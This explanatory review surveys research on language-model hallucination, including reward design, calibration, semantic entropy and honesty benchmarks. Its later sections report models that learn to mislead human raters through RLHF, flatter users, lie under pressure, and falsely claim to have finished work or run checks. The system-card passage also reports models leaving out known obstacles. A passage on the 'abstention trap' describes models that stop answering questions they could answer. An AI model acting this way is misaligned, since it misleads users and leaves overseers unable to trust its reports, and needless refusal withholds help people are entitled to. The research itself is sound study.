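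OpenAI's reasoning models of early 2025 gave many false answers. PC Gamer's *ChatGPT's hallucination problem is getting worse according to OpenAI's own tests* cites a New York Times report that o3 hallucinated 33% of the time on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. That was more than twice the rate of o1, an earlier reasoning model. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's figures for the smaller o4-mini, which answered 75% of SimpleQA questions wrongly and abstained on 1%.

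These rates are what one would expect if the reward encouraged guessing, but they don't prove that it did, because the difference between o1 and o3 may not come from the reward.

The increase did not last. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart based on real ChatGPT use, shows at least one major incorrect claim in 22.0% of o3's responses and 4.8% of its successor GPT-5-thinking's. Correct claims per response fell only from 7.7 to 7.2, so the newer model did not improve merely by saying less. GPT-4o, which does not reason before it answers, had a rate of 20.6%, close to o3's. Training a model to reason therefore does not necessarily make it hallucinate more.

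Companies' own hallucination figures need some caution. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it changed the model's hallucination rate on the launch page from 4.2% to 2%, and that of the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. Fortune (2026) found the changes in archived copies of the page. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimate. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* advertises "a significant step up on factuality and coding" for a model it released in October 2026. Launch announcements like these compare finished products, which can differ in data, size and rewards all at once, so they cannot show which change helped.

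### The hallucination tax

Better evidence comes from testing the same model before and after reinforcement learning. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Both before and after, they gave the models questions that have no answer and counted how often the models identified them as unanswerable. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct identified 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. All four models got worse on all three sets of unanswerable questions.

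In one example, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers, and the problem gives the average of the rest and asks which number was erased. The original problem said where the list began, but the altered version doesn't. A model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

The study's remedy was to change the training data. Shi and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to make ordinary problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary fact. They replaced 10% of the training problems with these, with "I don't know" as the correct response. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recognised 85% of the unanswerable word problems, compared with 8% after ordinary training. Its refusal rate on unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, rose from 9% to 99%, even though all the added examples were mathematical. Its accuracy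 on answerable problems fell moderately, from 90% to 85% on school mathematics and from 57% to 50% on a harder competition.

This is good evidence for the data view. Both runs used the same binary scoring, with one point for the expected response and nothing otherwise, and only the mix of questions changed. A defender of the claim can fairly say that the reward had encouraged bluffing because the training data included no questions for which bluffing was wrong.

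However, these questions have no answer, and under this reward a model would still earn nothing for abstaining on a question that has one, such as the title of Kalai's dissertation. To teach abstention on such questions, a developer would again have to find out which answers each model can't give correctly.

All five tests of lost accuracy were mathematical, so they also don't show how many answerable factual questions the models began to refuse. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the added problems, which o3-mini had rewritten, and found that about 13% were faulty. After training on the 10% mixture, the smallest model still recognised only 4% of the unanswerable word problems. Its refusals didn't rise substantially until the mixture reached 30%.

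### Changing the reward

Reward experiments test the data claim most directly when two copies of a model get the same questions and only the scoring differs. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the same starting models under two scoring rules. Both gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, but the two-way reward gave −1 for an abstention and the three-way reward gave 0. The three-way reward is Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 50%.

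Their training method, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times. It then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the two-way reward gives them all −1 and the model learns nothing from the question. Under the three-way reward, the abstentions score above the average and become more likely.

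If the group also contains right answers, abstaining becomes less likely when they outnumber the wrong ones, because the average of the three-way scores is then above zero, and more likely when they are outnumbered. The method thus applies the 50% threshold without anyone having to measure the model's confidence.

The table shows averages over four sets of factual questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered without documents. The last row is for a strict version of R-Tuning, which relabelled a question as "I don't know" only if the model failed all 256 attempts to answer it.

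| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |

The two-way reward raised accuracy by almost 5 points, but it also raised wrong answers by 10 points because the model stopped abstaining. It gave a false answer to every question it didn't get right, a hallucination rate of 100%, compared with 30% under the three-way reward.

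Compared with the two-way reward, the three-way reward lowered accuracy by 5.7 points and the rate of wrong answers by 42.8 points. That trade is worthwhile unless a wrong answer does less than about an eighth as much harm as a right answer does good.

When the researchers gave Llama documents with each question, it gave 47.7% wrong answers under the two-way reward and 18.8% under the three-way reward. Changing the reward prevented more false answers than supplying documents did. But under the three-way reward, the documents raised the share of right answers from 31.0% to 44.4%, which no scoring rule could do if the model had never learned the facts.

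The comparison with R-Tuning matters for the weak data claim, that money spent on data removes more false answers than money spent on anything else. Llama gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones with the three-way reward than with R-Tuning, which fine-tunes a model on selected examples. Qwen2.5-7B gave slightly fewer wrong answers with R-Tuning (11.3% against 12.9%), but only about half as many right ones. A proper test of the weak claim would also have to match the two methods' costs.

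### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, describe a cleaner experiment. They started from a single base model, Qwen2.5-7B, and trained it on 20,000 questions in two ways. The first used the ordinary reward for a right answer. The second also had the model state its confidence, q, as a number between 0 and 1, and rewarded it by

R = c − (q − c)²

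where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to judge predictions of events such as rain. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 with 90% confidence but only −0.01 with 10% confidence.

If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the reported confidence q equals p, and the model then earns p² on average. It therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence accurately. Deliberately wrong answers given with zero confidence incur no penalty, but they also earn nothing, so an honest answer with any chance of being right earns more on average.

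Damani and colleagues show that the logarithmic score, another common measure of forecasts, would not work as the penalty. Under that score, an answer with a 20% chance of being right and an honestly stated confidence would earn about −0.30 on average, so the model would do better by giving an answer it knew to be wrong.

Each training question came with eight paragraphs, and two thirds of the questions lacked some or all of the relevant paragraphs. The table gives the results on similar questions and on six other tests. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy, so 0 is perfect.

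| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the same starting model and training questions, changing only the reward turned a badly overconfident model into one whose average confidence was close to its accuracy, and accuracy fell by less than one point. On unfamiliar tests, the ordinary reward made calibration worse than the base model's, while the new reward made it considerably better.

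But about 38% of the answers on the first test were still wrong. The new reward leaves these errors in place but lowers the model's stated confidence in them. A false answer openly marked as doubtful is not a hallucination under the working definition. A developer could also have the model withhold every answer below a chosen confidence.

Withholding answers below a confidence threshold would work less well than a calibration error of 0.03 suggests. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model had assigned higher confidence to the right one 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A threshold strict enough to block most wrong answers would therefore also block many right ones.

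*RL-ARC* (October 2026) builds on this reward. It also subtracts the Brier score from the reward for a right answer, aiming to improve calibration without losing much accuracy.

### Models that abstain too much

A penalty can also teach a model to abstain when it should answer. Wei and colleagues' hardest test, MuSiQue, requires combining several facts. When Llama took it without documents, switching from the two-way to the three-way reward cut wrong answers from 83.6% to 16.0%, but also halved right answers, from 16.4% to 8.2%. On another of the four tests, made up of ordinary search questions, right answers fell only from 47.4% to 43.8%. An average over several tests can hide a large drop on one of them.

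*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why a model can get stuck answering "I don't know". A method such as GRPO learns from differences in score within a group of attempts at the same question. Once a model abstains on every attempt, all the scores are the same and the reward no longer pushes it back towards answering. Developers usually add a second term that keeps the model close to its starting version, but the paper argues that this safeguard can fail too. It cites several teams that had similar difficulties in practice, including what some call an "abstention trap".

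The paper treats successes like Wei and colleagues' as compatible with its theory, which does not predict that every three-way reward will fail. Its own fix resembles Damani and colleagues' method, in which the model always gives an answer and reports its confidence separately. The fix also requires the reward for a correct answer to outweigh the reward for accurate confidence.

### Choosing the threshold

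Every penalty for wrong answers implies a confidence threshold for answering, and the right threshold depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than misstating how much weight a lift can carry. In the published guidelines for its models, OpenAI ranks right answers first, no answer second and wrong answers last, but doesn't say how much worse a wrong answer is. Training a model with a penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, which is far too low for a question about a drug dose and possibly too high for someone who wants ideas to check.

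Stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question would solve this problem on a test. Kalai and colleagues concede that ordinary users rarely state one, so a model would have to infer from the question how much a mistake would matter. A model could instead report its confidence with every answer and let the user decide whether to rely on it. But some people ignore such warnings, and a doubtful answer may then do more harm than no answer.

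### Tasks without an answer key

All these rewards require a person or program to decide whether an answer is right. Damani and colleagues compared the model's answers with a reference answer, word for word, and used a program to check the mathematics. Nobody has a reference answer for a legal strategy or a new scientific explanation. Even a biography is hard to grade, because it contains many claims, and a rule that fails the whole text for one false date encourages the model to write very little.

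Developers can have another language model grade answers, or use people's preferences. Kalai and colleagues warn that language-model graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics, which would reward the bluffing that a penalty is meant to discourage. Three-way scoring also has no natural place for a partial answer. "Sometime in autumn" is a true and useful reply to the question about Kalai's birthday, but a grader who expects a date may mark it as wrong or as an abstention.

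Damani and colleagues' two models learned from the same questions and the same answer key, so better data cannot explain why one was so much more overconfident than the other. The best defence of the data view against these experiments is that good rewards depend on accurate data. If the key contains a myth, a reward for matching the key teaches the model the myth, and a penalty for wrong answers punishes the model for contradicting it.

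## Whether models can tell what they do not know

Kalai and Vempala's theorem implies that calibrated base models must state some falsehoods, yet many researchers propose calibration as a cure for hallucination. Both claims can be right because "calibration" means something different in each.

### Two senses of calibration

The theorem is about distribution calibration, where the probabilities a model gives to texts match how often such texts occur in its training distribution. The proposed cure is confidence calibration, where a model's confidence in its answers matches how often they are right.

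In the earlier birthday example, the model has to name a birthday missing from its training text and gives each date a probability of 1/365. Only one of the 365 dates is correct for each person, so these probabilities are right on average. The model therefore has perfect distribution calibration, even though almost every date it names is wrong.

The 1/365 would be a good measure of confidence, but the user sees only a date. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala illustrate calibration with a weather forecaster. When she gives a 30% chance of rain, it should rain 30% of the time. A base model is more like a forecaster who doesn't report the 30% and instead announces "rain" on a random 30% of those days and "dry" on the rest. She announces rain as often as it falls, but 42% of her announcements are wrong.

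A developer could make the model answer "I don't know" whenever its best date has a probability below 50%. That would remove the false dates, and the model would lose distribution calibration, consistent with the theorem, but its confidence figures would stay as accurate as before. In practice, this approach depends on real models having a reliable measure of confidence that developers can use.

### Asking a model about its own answers

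Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, looked for such a measure in Anthropic's base models, which had up to 52 billion parameters. They had a model answer a question, then asked it whether that answer was true or false and recorded the probability it gave to "True". Without examples in the prompt, the probabilities were mostly near 50% and poorly calibrated. With 20 solved examples, the probabilities became reasonably accurate, and answers rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than answers in general. Showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them also helped.

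The models were much worse at rejecting all the answers offered. When the researchers replaced the last option in exam questions with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

Kadavath and colleagues then trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. They collected 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share of correct answers as the training target. The largest model predicted an 18% chance that it would correctly answer which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. The prediction rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question, although the model had been trained only on questions without articles.

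A score like this might measure only how hard a question is for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of equal size trained on different text. On questions that only the first model could answer, its average score was 46% and the second's was 41%. On questions that only the second could answer, the first model's average score was 41% and the second's was 48%. The score therefore depends partly on the particular model, but the differences are small, and much of the score may reflect general difficulty.

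### Calibration after post-training

These were mostly base models. Chatbots go through further training that can distort their probabilities, as the *GPT-4 Technical Report* showed, but some of this distortion is easy to correct. Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested a model that Anthropic had trained with reinforcement learning and found it badly overconfident. They largely corrected this on three tests by raising the model's temperature setting to 2.5, which flattens its probabilities. A 99% probability for one of two options, for example, becomes about 86%. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) describes a correction that uses a small base model as a reference and needs no answer key. With Gemma 3 12B as the reference, it reduced GPT-4o's average calibration error from 21.2% to 7.0%.

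Corrections of this kind make the numbers more realistic, but mainly by lowering the high ones together. They do little to separate right answers from wrong ones, which a developer must do to decide which answers to withhold.

### Semantic entropy

Another approach is to ask a model the same question several times and see whether its answers agree. But a model can word one answer in many ways, and a program that compares strings would count "Paris" and "It's Paris" as disagreement. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar et al.) solves this by comparing the answers' meanings.

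Their method samples ten answers to a question. A second language model then checks pairs of answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. Finally, the method calculates the entropy, −Σ p ln p, with one p for each group. In the simplest form, p is the share of the ten answers in the group. One version of R-Tuning uses the same formula, but with one p for each answer instead of each meaning.

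Ten wordings of "Paris" form one group and give an entropy of zero. Seven answers with one meaning and three with another give 0.61, and ten different birthdays give 2.30, the maximum for ten answers. A developer can withhold an answer when the entropy is too high.

Across six models and five sets of questions, the method ranked a random right answer as more certain than a random wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 69% for both entropy without the grouping and a classifier trained on the model's internal state, and 70% for Kadavath's true-or-false question. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that models are better at recognising what they don't know than earlier work had suggested, but don't know that they have this ability.

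Grouping answers by meaning sometimes goes wrong. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered 1 October 1998 and sometimes just 1998. The method put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

Long answers are harder to compare, because two accurate biographies of one person may cover different parts of a life. The researchers split GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. Disagreement among these answers identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true.

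### Why base models have usable confidence

Semantic entropy is useful only if a model's answers vary more when it is likely to be wrong. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested a stricter version of this condition in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, running more than 650 experiments at Apple. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers agree, the confidence is 70%. If the model is calibrated, the most common answer should be right on about 70% of such questions.

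Base models, even those with fewer than a billion parameters, nearly always met this standard when they answered trivia and mathematics questions directly. The small models got far fewer answers right, but their answers also varied more.

The explanation resembles the argument for why pretraining keeps δ small in Kalai and colleagues' theorem. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%. Training could improve its predictions by making every wording of its most likely answer slightly less probable. To make that adjustment from the first word, the model needs an internal estimate of which answer it is about to give. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model's confidence is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would improve its predictions. They assume, with only partial proof, that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn. If they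 are right, the training that makes base models guess also makes their confidence in those guesses meaningful.

The explanation also predicts that calibration should fail on hard mathematics problems, because a model can't estimate its final answer before it has worked through the problem. Base models that reasoned step by step were miscalibrated on mathematics, as predicted. They were underconfident, since the most common answer to a school problem was almost always right but was often only slightly more common than the others.

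Many post-trained models were overconfident instead. In three versions of one Mistral model, ordinary fine-tuning on examples did little harm to calibration, but a later stage of training on pairs of better and worse answers damaged it considerably. Chatbots usually get some training of the second kind, so a developer can't assume that a chatbot is as well calibrated as its base model.

### Features that mark familiar names

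Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) also looked for the signal inside the model. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, they used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into many features, only a few of them active at a time. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

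They found that, across all four kinds of name, one feature was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones. The first responded to "Michael Jordan" and the film *12 Angry Men*, and the second to "Michael Joordan" and the invented *20 Angry Men*.

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the model uses these features by changing them while the chat version of the smallest model answered questions. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could make it refuse to discuss a famous basketball player. Removing the feature from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. The model normally declined to answer when asked about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it invented an answer when the researchers strengthened the "known" feature.

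These interventions were about twice the size of the model's normal internal state, and their effects were weaker in larger models. Still, the researchers found both features in the base model, so fine-tuning seems to have trained the chat version to refuse based on a distinction that pretraining had already produced.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, Claude has a default circuit that leads it to decline questions, and features for familiar names switch that circuit off. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes a test in which Claude declined to answer a question about an invented person, Michael Batkin, but made up an answer after researchers artificially activated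 the familiarity features.

The circuit can misfire without interference. If a name activates Claude's familiarity features, they may still switch off the refusal when Claude lacks the particular fact, and Claude then guesses. This could explain the invented titles for Kalai's dissertation. He has published widely, so his name may well be familiar to a model that hasn't learned the title. But those answers came from other models, and nobody has traced how they were produced.

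Familiarity also does not guarantee accuracy. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a follow-up on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Gemma, prompted in Arabic, confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. The familiarity features worked as usual, so they did not indicate that the stored fact was wrong.

### Stated confidence in 2026

Most users can't inspect features or sample ten answers, so they have to rely on a chatbot's stated certainty. Tests from 2026 give mixed results. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score, the squared gap between confidence and result. Two models beat the human tester. Larger models and longer reasoning generally helped, but the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and newer models weren't always better than older ones.

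Several models had reasonable accuracy but scored worse than a baseline of calibrated random guessing. Overconfidence can produce this result. With four options, someone who guesses at random and always reports 25% confidence scores 0.19, where lower is better. A model that is right 60% of the time but always reports 95% confidence scores 0.36.

A model's confidence ratings can be too high and still rank questions usefully. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) covers 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra greatly overestimated how many it could resolve, but its ratings helped pick out the promising ones. A mathematician could use them to decide what to try first, but not to predict how many attempts would succeed.

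*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a small case study, tested six models on the more unusual task of guessing authors' ages from their writing. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher for wrong answers. The models that made the worst mistakes reported confidence of 73–88%. Low confidence would have been a poor guide to which answers from Gemini, GPT-4o or Grok an editor should check.

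None of these tests examined the models' internals, so a model that states its confidence inaccurately may still have a better signal internally. Kalai and colleagues propose judging models by what they do. An examiner would set different confidence thresholds for the same questions and check whether the model answers only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold. This test, which they call behavioural calibration, doesn't require the model to state a number.

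### Fewer false answers without new data

If a model already has a signal that an answer is doubtful, developers can prevent some false answers without adding or correcting any text. Semantic entropy does this without changing the model's weights, as did the safeguard Kalai's team tried on GPT-5, which withheld an answer when two attempts disagreed. Developers can also build the signal into the model through fine-tuning examples or rewards.

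These results count against treating a false answer as proof that the training data was inadequate. The model had enough information to avoid the error, though not to give the right answer. Defenders of the data view can fairly reply that the signal came from pretraining text, though it was ordinary text that nobody had corrected for the purpose. A better reply is that withholding an answer leaves the user without the fact, which only a source that contains it can supply.

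Cleaner data also helps with the errors that these methods miss. If a model has learned from hundreds of pages that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, it may give that answer ten times out of ten, so the measured entropy is zero. Farquhar stressed to Communications of the ACM that his method doesn't detect consistent errors. Filtering data and sampling answers therefore catch largely different errors, and a developer who used only one would miss many that the other catches.

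Signals trained on one kind of question can also fail on another. Kadavath and colleagues trained their largest model to predict its own success, once on trivia alone and once on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and programming. The table shows how often each version gave a higher score to a question the model could answer than to one it couldn't. Guessing would give 50%.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on all four kinds |
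|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 86% | 87% |
| Arithmetic | 93% | 99% |
| Story completion | 61% | 85% |
| Programming | 69% | 88% |
| School mathematics problems (in neither training set) | 62% | 75% |

When trained only on trivia, the model gave low scores to nearly all the story questions, so a fixed threshold would have blocked most of the right answers too. Training on more kinds of question helped a great deal, which supports choosing data well. The trained classifier in Farquhar's comparison also got worse on unfamiliar kinds of question. Semantic entropy, which isn't trained on example questions, performed steadily across models and subjects.

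Comparing several sampled answers takes more computation, however. Generating ten samples takes roughly ten times the work of writing one answer, and if all ten differ in meaning, the second model has to make up to 90 checks. This may be acceptable for a question about a drug dose but not for every message to a popular chatbot. Using internal features takes far less computation, since the model computes its internal state anyway, but it requires access to that state. Companies that rent a closed model usually don't have that access, so they have to pay for the extra samples or rely on the model's stated confidence.

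## Training models to be honest about uncertainty

A company that relies on a chatbot's stated confidence needs that confidence to reflect any internal signs of doubt in the model. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make models behave as their developers and users intend, want developers to train for this directly.

The alignment argument concerns false answers that a model gives despite signs of doubt, such as the three different birthdays the DeepSeek model gave for Kalai. Adding the true date to the training text would fix that answer, but the model would still guess when asked about the next unfamiliar name. On this view, it guesses because of how developers trained it to respond, not because of which facts they taught it.

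### Ignorance without intent

Sceptics reply that this describes ignorance as dishonesty. If a user asks about a PDF that failed to load, the model may write something the PDF could plausibly contain, and given the conversation so far, this will often be what the user hoped to read. An invented answer that pleases the user is therefore weak evidence that the model intended to deceive. Sceptics see hallucination as a failure of capability, to be fixed by supplying the missing knowledge or building a better model.

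The sceptics are probably right about intent, but the alignment argument doesn't depend on intent. It requires only a sign of doubt that training could have connected to the answer, as fine-tuning seems to have done with the familiarity features in Gemma. This limits where the argument applies, because a model that repeats a myth every time has no sign of doubt to report. Disagreement that appears only across ten sampled answers may also be of no use to a model writing a single answer.

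### Accuracy and honesty

A model is accurate if its beliefs match the world, and honest if its statements match its beliefs. Researchers usually take a model's belief to be the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt pushes it either way. A model that has learned the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and repeats it, is inaccurate but honest. A model that rejects the myth when asked plainly, but endorses it because it has been instructed to sell an arthritis remedy, is accurate but dishonest.

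In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that many supposed tests of honesty actually measure accuracy, and they measure the two separately. Their honesty test first elicits the model's belief, then pressures the model to lie and checks whether it contradicts that belief.

Suppose two models each answer 100 such questions. The first has 60 correct beliefs and contradicts 10 of its beliefs under pressure, while the second has 90 correct beliefs and contradicts 40. The second lies four times as often, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would prefer it.

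*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) sorts the test's more than 1,500 examples into six kinds. Some press the model to misreport well-known facts or to defend a falsehood it has already stated. Others ask it to invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or write disinformation. In the sixth kind, the model's instructions give it facts privately and encourage it to tell the user a false story. These examples skip the belief questions because the facts are already in the prompt.

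Ren and colleagues found that larger models had more accurate beliefs but were no more honest. Most leading models of the time scored well on truthfulness tests, yet they often lied under pressure. Size and data quality are different, but both are supposed to help by improving a model's beliefs, and in this study better beliefs did not come with more honesty.

We can learn much less from the test about ordinary hallucination. Nobody pressed the three chatbots to invent a thesis title. A model that writes disinformation on request is also partly following instructions, which is a different fault from guessing. And a model that gives a new birthday each time has no settled belief about the date to contradict. The only possible dishonesty in its answer is the confidence implied by the flat statement, and MASK wasn't built to measure that.

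Ren and colleagues also made models more honest with representation engineering, which changes a model's internal state as it answers. This adds no facts, so at least some of the dishonesty did not come from missing knowledge.

### What human raters reward

Developers often train chatbots on human preferences. A rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. From many such choices, a second model learns to give each answer a reward r, usually by assuming that

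P(rater prefers a to b) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a)))

If raters choose a confident answer over a cautious one 70% of the time, the confident answer gets about 0.85 more reward. Reinforcement learning then makes high-reward answers more likely. This reduces falsehoods that raters recognise, which helps explain why post-trained models repeat fewer common misconceptions.

The trouble starts where raters can't tell. Suppose a rater compares a guess with "I don't know". The guess has a probability p of being right, and the rater spots a false answer with probability c. The rater picks the abstention only after spotting an error, so the guess wins more than half the time whenever

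p > 1 − 1/(2c)

A rater who spots 80% of errors favours guesses with more than a 37.5% chance of being right. A rater who spots fewer than half favours every guess, even one certain to be wrong. For a question like Kalai's thesis title, few raters would spot a wrong answer without looking up the title, so training on their preferences would teach the model to invent one.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with this kind of feedback and gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers more often after the training, by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming problems.

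Raters also like agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found that people, and the reward models that imitate them, sometimes rate a well-written answer that flatters the user's opinion above a correct one. OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too agreeable. It later wrote that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped weaken the signal that limited flattery.

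### Teaching models to prefer the accurate answer

One response is to keep preference training but base the preferences on accuracy. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, had Llama 2 write several answers to the same request and split each into claims. In one version, a program checked the claims against Wikipedia. The other version used no reference text and scored each claim by how consistently the model answered repeated questions about it, much as Farquhar's team later did with biographies. Training then favoured the higher-scoring answer.

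On topics outside the training set, the seven-billion-parameter model's error rate was 58% lower in biographies and 40% lower in medical answers than that of Llama 2 Chat, Meta's chatbot version. Meta trained its version on different examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the preference training. The error rate is also a share of claims, so it doesn't show how many true claims the model stopped making. The version trained without reference text is still informative because its training signal came entirely from the model's own consistency, though that signal would also reward any myth the model repeats reliably.

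*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that two stages of ordinary post-training encourage hallucination. Fine-tuning on human-written answers taught Llama 2 to state things it had not learned in pretraining, and the reward stage favoured long, detailed answers, which contain more claims that can be false. For requests that call for facts, the team replaced the human answers with ones written by the base model and added preference pairs ranked by accuracy. The resulting model scored 5.6 points higher than an ordinarily trained one on a test that checks biographies claim by claim. It also won 51.2% of the time in an automated comparison of how well the two followed instructions, so the gain came with no noticeable loss of helpfulness.

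Defenders of the data view can claim half of that result, since replacing the fine-tuning answers is a choice of data. The other half came from correcting for the raters' preference for detail, which they would have had even if all the pretraining text were true.

### Rewarding confessions

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) prompted GPT-5-Thinking, after it had answered, to report where it had fallen short of its instructions. A grader scored this confession only for honesty, and the score did not affect the reward for the original answer.

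The method depends on scoring the answer and the admission separately. If admitting a bluff lowered the score for the answer, reinforcement learning would teach the model to hide its bluffs. With separate scores, a model can earn one reward for a successful guess and another for admitting that it guessed. The researchers assume that admitting misbehaviour is usually easier than inventing a story to cover it up, and they found some support for this, especially where the misbehaviour was flagrant.

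Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, including hallucination, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This figure may make the model look more honest than it is, because it depends on how often the model misbehaves as well as how often it then fails to confess. A model that misbehaved in 5% of cases and confessed in hardly any of them would score about the same. The team also reports that training made confessions only modestly more honest, because the model often confessed honestly without it.

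This last finding supports the alignment argument more than the 4.4% does. If a model states a doubtful claim flatly and then reports the doubt when asked, information about its uncertainty was available but missing from the answer. But confession doesn't prevent the false answer, so the user benefits only if the developer displays the confession or uses it to block the answer.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

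OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), which reports the model's safety tests, has separate sections for hallucination and for deception of users. To test for hallucination, OpenAI reran real ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. It counted how many new responses contained any error and how many repeated the reported one. Astra made errors in substantially fewer responses than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the reported errors.

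These conversations were unusually prone to error, so the rates don't describe everyday use. The selection may also favor Astra. If GPT-5.6 Sol gave some of the answers that users reported, the test includes questions chosen because Sol failed them.

The deception tests bear more directly on whether a model is ignorant or dishonest. In one, the task would normally require a web search, but the search tool is unavailable, and the model fails if its final message doesn't admit this. Missing knowledge about the world can't excuse a failure, since the model only has to report what happened during the task. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. Another test uses programming tasks chosen to tempt the model, and counts how often it falsely claims to have finished work or run checks. Sol did so four times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the standing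 instructions that discourage such deception in its products.

It is hard to say what produced the improvement because OpenAI changed data and rewards together. It writes that its alignment changes ranged from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. Its account of values training describes many worked examples of its published guidelines for model behaviour. In the passages on data and on values training, OpenAI doesn't identify the datasets or explain how it scored "I don't know" against a wrong answer. Those details would be the most useful for separating the effects of data and rewards.

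The trend has not been steadily upward either. In October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) listed a test called "Blocker Deception" alongside the broken search tool, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has a section on it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that OpenAI found both GPT-6.2 models matched GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. It is hard to attribute these omissions by more capable models to ignorance, since the models had already encountered the obstacles.

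Anthropic treats honesty as a group of properties. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists three of them: asserting only what the model believes, expressing appropriate uncertainty, and not creating false impressions by other means. A model that believes a myth could repeat it and still satisfy the first property, but TruthfulQA would count the answer as untruthful. Anthropic therefore also tests for factual hallucinations and, separately, for hallucinations about the model's input. The summary describes honesty as a core training objective and reports that the model beat earlier Claude models on nearly every honesty measure.

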